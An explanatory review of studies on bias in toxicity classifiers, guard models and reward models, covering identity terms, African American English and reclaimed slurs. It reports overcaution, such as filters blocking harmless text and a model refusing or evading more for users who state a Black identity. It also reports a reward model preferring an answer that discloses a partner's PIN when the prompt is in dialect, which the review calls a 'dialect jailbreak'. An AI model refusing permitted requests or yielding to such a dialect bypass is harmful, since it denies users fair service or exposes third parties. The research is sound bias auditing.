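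In a larger test, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with one of 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that advocacy and professional groups recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by an average of only 0.007. Phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by an average of 0.057. The effect was clearly larger than average for some types of disability, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn that the bias could lead to disproportionate flagging. But a change of 0.007 would rarely push a comment over a threshold. The serious problem seems to be with short self-descriptions, which fits what Borkan and colleagues found about length.

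Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a cause in the forum comments that Jigsaw had released. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic. They then compared comments that mentioned it with comments that didn't, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments in each group so that a surplus of toxic comments couldn't explain any difference. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were still much more common in the comments that mentioned mental illness. People bring up mental illness when they discuss shootings and homelessness, often with good intentions, and a model may learn to associate it with these grim topics.

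This doesn't explain the score for "a deaf person", because each of the other types of disability had fewer than 100 labelled comments. The problem also occurs outside Perspective. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) found significant bias against people with disabilities in two versions of Toxic-BERT, a freely available toxicity classifier.

### Does the word really predict abuse?

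The link these classifiers learn between identity words and toxicity may reflect a real pattern in their training data. In the Wikipedia data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were probably toxic. Google writes that Jigsaw audited its training data again after users complained, and found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were correctly labelled toxic. (Dixon and colleagues' counts support "most" for "gay" but not for "black" or "muslim", so Google may be describing other data or speaking loosely.) Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning* argues that even perfectly representative raters wouldn't solve the problem. If every training comment that mentions sexuality is an attack, the model will probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

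Treating an identity word as a sign of toxicity can improve a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a model can detect only whether a comment contains "gay". It makes about 270 mistakes if it blocks all 640 or so such comments in the Wikipedia data, and about 370 if it allows them all. Training favors fewer mistakes, so the model learns to block them all. Every harmless comment containing the word is then blocked, a false positive rate of 100%, and the harm falls entirely on people who want to talk about being gay.

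The main weakness of the defence is that the 58% figure describes a large group of comments, while a filter has to judge each comment individually. The other four words in "I am a gay man" are also evidence, and hardly anyone uses that sentence as abuse. It should be compared with comments that say something similar, few of which are toxic. The 58% figure is therefore a poor estimate for this sentence on statistical grounds alone, regardless of fairness. The classifier relies on it because its training data contained too few examples of people describing themselves.

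The correlation also varies from place to place. On a forum for gay parents, perhaps 1% of comments containing "gay" are abusive. A moderation service that hasn't adjusted to the forum will score those comments the same as it would anywhere else.

The objection is stronger when a text has almost no context. If someone replies to a stranger's photo with the single word "gay", a hostile reading may well be more likely, and the word's history as an insult is evidence for it. A filter also can't ignore identity terms, because the target is the only difference between "I hate all gay people", which is hate speech, and "I hate all Mondays", which isn't. The filter should weigh an identity term together with what the sentence says about the group, and give the term very little weight alone.

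Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, a property of the model, from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the model's score. If a site automatically deletes everything above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss gay life there. A correlation of 58% is a poor reason to delete a comment automatically, though a decent reason to have a person review it. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, while other writers have to wait. If the site publishes comments in batches, the bias may not affect writers.

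### Perspective in 2026

The problem persists, although the newest evidence is messy. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of how well hate speech detectors handle text written by language models. They asked nine models for positive, neutral and hateful text about 34 identity groups. For text about gay people, the detector Perspective flagged 87 items correctly as hate speech and 508 incorrectly, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. One wrongly flagged text began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the other detectors also produced many false positives for this group. Becker and colleagues suspect this is because "gay" has a history of being used as an insult.

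GPT-5-mini, a language model, labelled most of the new texts and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 900. When it confused hateful and harmless text, it usually labelled harmless text as hateful. Such errors would hide false positives, so they probably didn't create the result. The thresholds are a bigger worry because Becker and colleagues chose the one that worked best overall for each detector, and they suspect that this choice caused the pattern. The pattern didn't appear when they checked the original study's results.

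The totals are also puzzling. The design produced 16,524 texts, 486 for each group, yet Perspective's flags for gay people add up to 595. That figure may cover more than one group or come from another dataset in the study, which also tested the detectors on human-written posts. The result is good evidence that a detector can still react wrongly to the word "gay" in 2026, but it doesn't provide a reliable error rate.

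Researchers will not be able to settle such questions by retesting Perspective after it closes on 31 December 2026. According to its closure notice, the reasons are advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and users will get no help moving to a replacement. The service was free and covered 18 languages, which helped make it a standard research tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

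Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version histories. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The 87% for "I am a gay black woman" therefore describes the 2017 model and may not have held in later years. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

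Some of the training data for Jigsaw's Perspective API will remain in use after it shuts down. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn in the documentation that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Both versions of Detoxify that Becker and colleagues tested were among the detectors that wrongly flagged text about gay people.

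## Why African American English is flagged more often

A filter can flag a text that doesn't name a group. "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary remark in African American English (AAE) and means only that the speaker saw him. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". A classifier can learn to associate a dialect with toxicity in the same way that it learns to associate the word "gay" with toxicity, from training data in which texts of that kind are usually labeled toxic. It is harder to say why they are labeled that way and which part of the dialect the classifier reacts to.

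### How researchers find the dialect

More than 30 million people speak AAE, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Not all African Americans speak it, and some of its speakers aren't African American. Besides using the habitual "be", speakers can leave out "is" ("Your mama a weight-lifter") and use several negatives for one negation ("I don't never have no problems"). Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, describe seven such features, all systematic and historically stigmatized as bad English.

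Most researchers who study the dialect in bulk use an estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016). They collected US tweets from 2013 that had coordinates and looked up the census area for each tweet, which usually had 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents across all the places the user had tweeted from. After they removed retweets, links and popular accounts, 59.2 million tweets remained.

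The model assumes that each of the four groups has its own vocabulary, and it guesses which vocabulary each word in a tweet came from. The probability that a word came from vocabulary *k* is proportional to

(how common the word is in vocabulary *k*) × (n_k + 10π_k) ÷ (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of those the model currently assigns to vocabulary *k*, and π_k is group *k*'s share of the population where the author tweets. The model updates these assignments repeatedly until they stabilize.

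The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten words. For a ten-word tweet from an area that is 20% Black, the second factor is (9 + 2) ÷ 19, or 0.58, if the model has assigned the other nine words to the Black-aligned vocabulary, and 2 ÷ 19, or 0.11, if it has assigned none of them. The words in a tweet can thus outweigh the neighbourhood, and the same person can write in two dialects. For a new tweet with no known location, the model gives the four groups equal weight and uses only the words.

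The results match what linguists know about African American English. "Iont" (I don't) was 931 times as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the others, and "talmbout" (talking about) was 810 times as common. Habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with Black-aligned language as in those by users with white-aligned language.

But the estimator was trained on location data, not self-reported race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between its scores and Twitter users' self-reported race, partly because many African Americans don't write in AAE on Twitter. The estimator also processes words one at a time, so it cannot directly detect a construction like "he be working".

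Researchers usually keep only text that scores above 80% or 90%, which produces an unrepresentative sample. Blodgett and colleagues found that the grammatical constructions they checked were most frequent in tweets scoring between 70% and 80%, and that the highest-scoring tweets were shorter than average. The highest-scoring tweets probably contain a lot of distinctive vocabulary but less distinctive grammar. If the n-word helps raise a tweet's score above the cutoff, a collection of "AAE tweets" will contain the word more often than AAE speakers use it, and any filter will look more biased against the dialect than it is.

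### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap and colleagues applied this estimator to two datasets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. One, by Davidson and others (2017), has 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other, by Founta and others (2018), has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

The correlation between AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42 in the first dataset, and the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36 in the second. Correlations with the most serious label in each dataset were much weaker, at slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the first and 0.14 for "hateful" in the second. Annotators tended to treat AAE as rude, and much less often as hateful.

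Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets that they had held back.

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second dataset: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset: abusive, hateful or spam tweets passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

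The first classifier was *more* accurate on AAE, even though it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets not labeled "offensive", because there were so few of those tweets. It got only 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so tweets without the label can have made up at most 12% of them (0.057 ÷ 0.463). A classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would have been about 88% accurate. The 46.3% is therefore an error rate for a small and unusual group of tweets, not the share of everyday AAE that a filter would block.

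In another respect, these figures may be too low, because a false positive here is a tweet that the classifier flagged and the annotators didn't. If annotators wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet appears in the table as a correct classification.

Sap and colleagues tested the classifiers on everyday tweets from Blodgett's collection. On average, the first classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a second set of 5.4 million tweets, by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap appears with either method, but the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.5 when researchers select users by race rather than by vocabulary.

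Perspective, in its December 2018 version, was the only filter in the study that websites used. The correlation between AAE and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.45 in the second hate speech dataset but 0.06 in a random sample from Blodgett's collection. In the survey data, the correlation between the score and having an African American author was 0.04. These figures suggest that results from hate speech datasets exaggerate what happened to ordinary tweets. They don't show that the harm was trivial, because a small group can have a low correlation even when it fares much worse than others.

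### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators misjudged AAE because they didn't know who was speaking. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the likely race of its author. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

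| What the workers saw | "Offensive to you?" | "Could offend anyone?" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly affected their ratings of whether the tweet offended them personally.

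The experiment shows that labels for the same tweet can change a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing a tweet's dialect. The instructions for the second and third groups also told workers that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and the third group saw examples with the expected answers. Workers may simply have followed these hints. A fourth group given the same hints but no information about individual tweets would have helped separate the two effects. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid looking prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have carried over to a filter.

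### The same pattern in five datasets

One flawed dataset could produce such a bias by accident. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) checked five datasets: the two that Sap and colleagues used, and one each from Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and colleagues.

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset. They chose a simple model, a logistic regression on words and phrases of up to three words, so that any bias would probably come from the data. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language the estimator rated at least 80% Black-aligned (1.1 million tweets) or white-aligned (14.5 million), drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

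| Training data | Who labelled it | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others | Crowdworkers | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
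| Founta and others | Crowdworkers | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

"Racism", in the Waseem and Hovy data, was the only label that a classifier gave significantly less often to Black-aligned tweets than to white-aligned ones. The classifier gave that label to well under 1% of either group. Most of the racist examples in those data were about Muslims.

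These percentages are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets as harmful or harmless. Davidson and colleagues concede that the two collections may contain different amounts of real abuse. They expected racist abuse to be more common in the white-aligned tweets, but had no such expectation for sexism. Their study covers a wider range of datasets, while Sap and colleagues measured actual errors, though against flawed labels. Both studies depend on the same estimator.

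### Annotators and search terms

These gaps could have four causes, which call for different remedies. The annotators' judgements and the search terms affect which tweets end up in the data and how they are labelled. The other two possible causes are the vocabulary and grammar that the classifier picks out in a tweet.

Annotators' racist beliefs, as well as their ignorance of the dialect, can affect how they rate AAE. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their answers to questions about their beliefs. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were also closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. Giving annotators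 information about the dialect may therefore reduce misunderstandings but won't necessarily correct ratings influenced by dislike of the people writing the tweets.

Using expert labellers didn't solve the problem either. A classifier trained on Waseem's data, which activists labelled, flagged Black-aligned tweets for sexism at twice the rate of white-aligned ones. At the other extreme, 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta data were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody checked whether they understood English well enough.

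The search terms used to collect tweets can cause bias even if every label is right. For the 2017 dataset, researchers searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are common in AAE and very common on Twitter, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, nearly all containing a word that annotators might call offensive. In the finished dataset, 77% of all tweets are labeled "offensive".

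Words like "finna" appear almost only in offensive tweets in such data, so a classifier trained on it may treat "finna" as evidence of toxicity, as happened with "gay". *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes more generally that classifiers can learn and even amplify a false link between AAE and abuse from perfectly labelled data. Better instructions for annotators would not fix that, so developers would also need harmless AAE tweets in the training data.

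### Swear words and the n-word

The n-word is the most obvious word that might explain the higher flagging rate. The spelling with "-a", which is often reclaimed, appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

Davidson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word or the b-word. Most gaps between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets as hate, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the b-word, however, the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets as hate, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

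Multiplying these rates by how often the words appear gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap they explain, though the calculation ignores tweets that contain both words. The two words account for about 40% of the gap in "hate" labels in both the 2017 data and the Founta data, but only about 20% of the gap in "offensive" labels and 13% of the gap in "abusive" labels. Much of the gap is therefore left to be explained by other swear words and other features of the dialect.

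Sap and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They removed all tweets containing a particular word, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this for other words. Removing tweets with the n-word lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05, but slightly raised the correlation with "abusive". No other single word made much difference. The n-word may therefore explain most of the link between AAE and "hateful" in that dataset, but the link with "abusive" is spread over many words.

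### Does the grammar matter?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, a language model that takes word order into account, on the 2017 data and part of the Founta data. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that the estimator rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Then they used a program to replace the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, and classified both versions.

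| Label | With swear words | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 data) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate (2017 data) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta data) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate (Founta data) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly matter a great deal, but the classifier still called 64% of the tweets offensive after their swear words were replaced, compared with 28% of all 50,000 tweets. Bad replacements explain some of these flags, since only 78% of a sample of 50 edited tweets were free of swear words and kept their meaning. Even if the classifier flagged the failed edits as often as the originals, it must have flagged about 55% of the successful ones. For example, it called "Nah you my man bruh" offensive, although "man" had replaced the n-word.

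To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction, such as "he be", "finna" and "ain't nobody". The classifier called between 25% and 29% of the tweets containing each kind offensive, about the same as the 28% for all the tweets. They concluded that these kinds of grammar have little effect on whether a tweet is called offensive.

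That conclusion is weaker than it looks because all 50,000 tweets were AAE, so the test compares AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. If the classifier penalized the dialect's grammar in general, it would penalize both groups, and the difference between them would still be close to zero. A list of phrases also can't detect a missing "is". The list includes plural forms of the n-word and the b-word, along with "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of every dialect use. Harris and colleagues recommend that future work compare each construction with its standard English equivalent.

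Grammar may not explain most of the gap, because the classic AAE constructions are rare in tweets. In a sample of AAE tweets from Blodgett's collection, Dunlap and McCoy found the habitual "be" in 0.4% of sentences, the missing "is" or "are" in 2.5%, and "done" as in "I done lost my wallet" in 0.1%. Even if a classifier flagged every one of those sentences, that would not produce the gap of 10.8 percentage points that Davidson and colleagues found for the label "offensive". More frequent features such as "ain't" could also add to the gap, as could respellings like "iont", which reflect pronunciation rather than grammar.

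*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on data from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Most tools still showed a bias related to African American English expressions after the analysis controlled for parts of speech, categories of vocabulary and the meaning of the text. Some of the tools measure sentiment rather than toxicity, so not all of this bias concerns filters.

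Profanity and grammar can also overlap in AAE. In "I saw his ass yesterday", the phrase "his ass" acts as a pronoun, and linguists treat it as a construction of its own, so a filter that penalizes "ass" as profanity also penalizes AAE grammar. Nobody seems to have settled how classifiers treat AAE sentences without swearing compared with standard English sentences that AAE speakers accept as equivalent. Existing sentence pairs are a poor basis for such a test. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the crowdworkers who "translated" AAE tweets for one well-known set of pairs were also told to change vocabulary and formality.

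Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Davidson and colleagues created the "offensive" label in 2017 partly to keep casual uses of the n-word out of the hate category. Critics replied that the word shouldn't count as offensive because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues accept that nobody should penalize African Americans for using it, but they ask what a filter should do when a white user says it to a Black user.

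### Reward models

Generative AI has created new ways for the same bias to enter. One is through the reward model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give high-scoring ones. Although the reward model doesn't block anything itself, as a safety filter does, it helps determine what the chatbot will later refuse.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules to turn the texts into African American English, ten for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation. All 17 models then chose the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

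Some of the mistakes concerned safety, and they show that bias against a dialect can make a chatbot too permissive as well as too strict. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model rightly preferred a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave a PIN. When another model was asked where to euthanize a sick dog, it preferred a sympathetic answer if the answers were in standard English, but a flat refusal if they were in AAE.

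Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models simply give AAE lower scores. All 17 did on the rule-made texts, and most of the effects were medium to large. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt. But the rule-made texts are also flawed. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5, and few people write long, formal answers in phonetic spelling. Some of the apparent bias against AAE may be models reasonably giving strange text lower scores.

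### Chatbots that hear a dialect

Chatbots may also treat people differently depending on whether they state their race or reveal it through dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user stated an identity, such as being a Black male sales executive. In others the user stated no identity but phrased the request in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English.

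Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the task 1,743 times, and stating a Black identity raised the probability of failure by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. Failures were far rarer when the request was in African American English (AAE). Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" because the dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

The paper's own counts suggest that most of the failures came from confusion. Only 38 of the 1,743 were refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reaction to half a sentence. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the request was in AAE and 95 times when it was in standard English with no stated identity, so AAE users did slightly worse than the last group. The white and Singaporean identities together account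 for another 848 evasions. Stating any identity seems to have confused the model, most of all when that identity was Black.

The study also used only one AAE request, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and kept the sentence to be completed in standard English. Its results are decent evidence that Gemma reacts to a stated race, but they show little about how a chatbot treats someone who writes in AAE throughout. The study also didn't test a separate filter.

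*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used real tweets to test six open models, which had to choose between an AAE and a standard English continuation of a text. All six leaned towards standard English even when the text was in AAE. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly, especially multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody". This is compatible with the findings of Harris and colleagues because the two studies measured different things, and a model can favour standard grammar over AAE grammar without rating the latter as toxic.

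### The missing test of guard models

Most of the evidence on toxicity comes from classifiers that researchers trained themselves on a few Twitter datasets. Perspective is the main exception. There seems to be no published test of guard models on AAE. The audit by Chance and Chang comes closest, but it covers reclaimed slurs, not the dialect around them. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tested how general-purpose language models, given a scoring guide, judge the toxicity of statements in several dialects, but it did not test products built for moderation.

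Guard models might be expected to do better than classifiers trained to detect rudeness. "I saw his ass yesterday" could count as rude, but it doesn't violate a policy against hate or threats. Guard models may still misjudge AAE, though, because language models see little of it in training, partly because filters remove it from the data. People with the same blind spots may also have labelled the examples that guard models learn from.

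To build its collection of tweets, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 AAE tweets into standard English. Gemini's safety filter blocked ten of them, or about one in 1,750. The study didn't run any white-aligned tweets through Gemini for comparison, and a company may set its filter more loosely for translation than a social network would for posts. The result is still mildly encouraging, because a filter that reacted to AAE the way the 2019 classifiers did would have blocked thousands.

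The finished collection pairs 17,479 real AAE tweets with standard English versions, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of the examples. An auditor could run both versions through a guard model with little compute, but would first need to set aside the pairs in which the translation dropped a swear word. Otherwise, the test would again mix the effects of dialect and profanity.

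## Reclaimed slurs and speech within a group

Many Black speakers use the n-word among friends, so even a filter that handled African American English perfectly would have to decide whether each use was friendly. That depends on who is speaking and to whom, which often isn't clear from the text. The same problem arises when gay men use the f-slur or women use the b-word among themselves.

### How a slur becomes friendly

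The philosopher Robin Jeshion introduced the distinction between pride and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group turns the word into an acceptable name for itself, as happened with "queer" and "Black", and outsiders can eventually use it too. In insular reclamation, group members use the word in a friendly way among themselves, but it remains an insult when an outsider says it.

Chance and colleagues explain that other theorists divide reclamation differently. Claudia Bianchi distinguishes casual use of a slur between friends from deliberate political reversal of its meaning. Adam Galinsky and others describe three levels: individuals apply the word to themselves, the group adopts it as a symbol, and outsiders accept its new value.

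The three best-studied slurs have had different histories. The b-word now appears in restaurant names and on a brand of lip balm. People can still lose their jobs for saying the n-word in public. Casual use of the f-slur was common in American entertainment in the early 2000s but became much less acceptable in the mid-2010s.

Pride reclamation is easier for filters to handle because friendly and neutral uses can eventually outnumber hostile ones. With insular reclamation, both meanings stay in use, and sometimes the same sentence can carry either. "Happy birthday, you old [f-word]" is affectionate from a close friend but threatening from a stranger who has found the recipient's address.

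Suppose people send that sentence 1,000 times, 700 times as a joke between friends and 300 times as harassment. A filter that scores only the text gives every copy the same score, so it either blocks all 700 jokes or lets through all 300 attacks. More training data won't help, because the jokes and attacks have identical text. Most real posts contain other clues, such as an emoji or a description of the writer, so filters can do better than this, but only up to a limit.

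### Drag queens and gender-queer authors

Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective API's toxicity scores for tweets by drag queens and by white nationalists, and found that many of the drag queens had higher average scores. Drag performers often trade insults playfully, which linguists call mock impoliteness, while white nationalists can argue for racial separation in polite language. Averages for whole accounts don't give a false positive rate, but the comparison shows that a score for rudeness can rate playful insults as more toxic than organised racism.

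Dorn and colleagues (2024) studied slurs used by gender-queer authors. According to Chance and colleagues, Dorn's team found that hate speech classifiers and language models disproportionately flagged harmless uses as harmful, even when given information about the author's identity.

### What community members say

Researchers often ask members of the targeted group to label reclaimed slurs, assuming they will mostly agree with one another. Chance and colleagues tested that assumption in April 2026 with a corpus of 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs.

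The researchers collected about 12,000 posts from Twitter (now X), added texts from existing datasets, and used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to select those with very high or very low scores for attacks on a group. Of the final 300 texts, 146 came from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors. The corpus therefore consists of difficult and extreme cases and can't show how often a filter goes wrong on a real website.

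The researchers recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI. Of 54 people who applied, 21 completed the task, for $45 each. Six annotators judged the n-word. Of the other two slurs, one had six annotators and the other had nine, but the paper is inconsistent about which had nine. For each text, annotators answered seven questions, including whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at, and whether a filter should report it as hate speech.

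Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when people agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and researchers usually consider 0.80 high. An alpha of 0.06 means that people disagreed 94% as often as they would have by chance.

| Agreement (alpha) | F-word | N-word | B-word |
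|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven questions | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Is it reclaimed, in either sense? | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

Annotators sometimes disagreed because context was missing. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post saying that b-words wanted "a lemonade moment", because one recognized a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought the post was nonsense. Other annotators had to judge a b-word that meant a dog and an f-word that meant a cigarette.

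Some of the disagreement reflected real differences within the groups. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they considered it the language of cisgender gay men. A study may still count this person and cisgender gay men as members of the same LGBTQ community.

Chance and colleagues regard the disagreement as meaningful, not as annotator error. The interviews support this view, but we can't tell from the study's design how much of the disagreement was error. The annotators received no training, some spoke English as a second language, and some said they couldn't easily distinguish pride from insular use. Twenty-one people from AI networks also can't represent three very large communities.

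Annotators' answers depended heavily on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group. They judged each text twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, excluding blank answers. The "gap" is the average difference between the share of annotators who would report a text and the identity attack score Perspective gave it.

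| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would report if the author is a member | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| Would report if the author is an outsider | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Perspective's gap, author a member | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Perspective's gap, author an outsider | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what annotators wanted when the writer was outside the group, but far from what they wanted when the writer was a member. Every text containing the word scored at least 0.40. In one post, the writer joked that someone was as drunk as the writer and their friends. Perspective scored it 0.74 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a member had written it. Another such post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

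The gaps are approximate because they are calculated by treating Perspective's score as the probability that a person would report the text, which it isn't. But Perspective gave each text only one score, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is entirely due to the annotators changing their assumption.

Members also don't accept everything other members write. As the first row of the table shows, they wanted a filter to report between a quarter and two fifths of the texts even when they imagined a member as the author.

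### Eight newer systems

In a later audit, Chance and Chang ran the same 300 texts through eight newer systems, with Perspective for comparison. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The others were the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama, which Chance and Chang call WildChat. They merged pride and insular uses into one label, "reclaimed", and treated the annotators' majority vote as the correct label. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed by that standard.

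Chance and Chang had the general-purpose models label each slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Most of the moderation systems can't produce those labels, so the researchers converted the systems' usual outputs. They counted a text as "derogatory" if Llama Guard, WildGuard or ShieldGemma flagged it, and set a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance:

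kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service exceeded 59% accuracy, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. The results for OpenAI's service need extra caution. It normally returns scores for categories such as hate, but the audit also reports written explanations obtained through an "integrated configuration", so a different model may have produced them.

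WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as a harmful request, along with nearly all the derogatory ones, so its verdict is almost no help in telling how a slur was used. The test was somewhat unfair, since WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and these texts weren't requests. However, people sometimes paste posts into chatbots to ask what they mean.

Llama Guard 3 usually put both reclaimed and derogatory uses in its hate category. OpenAI's service gave high hate and harassment scores to many reclaimed uses, but hate scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the b-word.

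### Is the n-word really the hardest?

The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that current systems disproportionately burden Black users, but say their results can't establish the cause. These kappas are weak evidence of that burden, though it may well be real.

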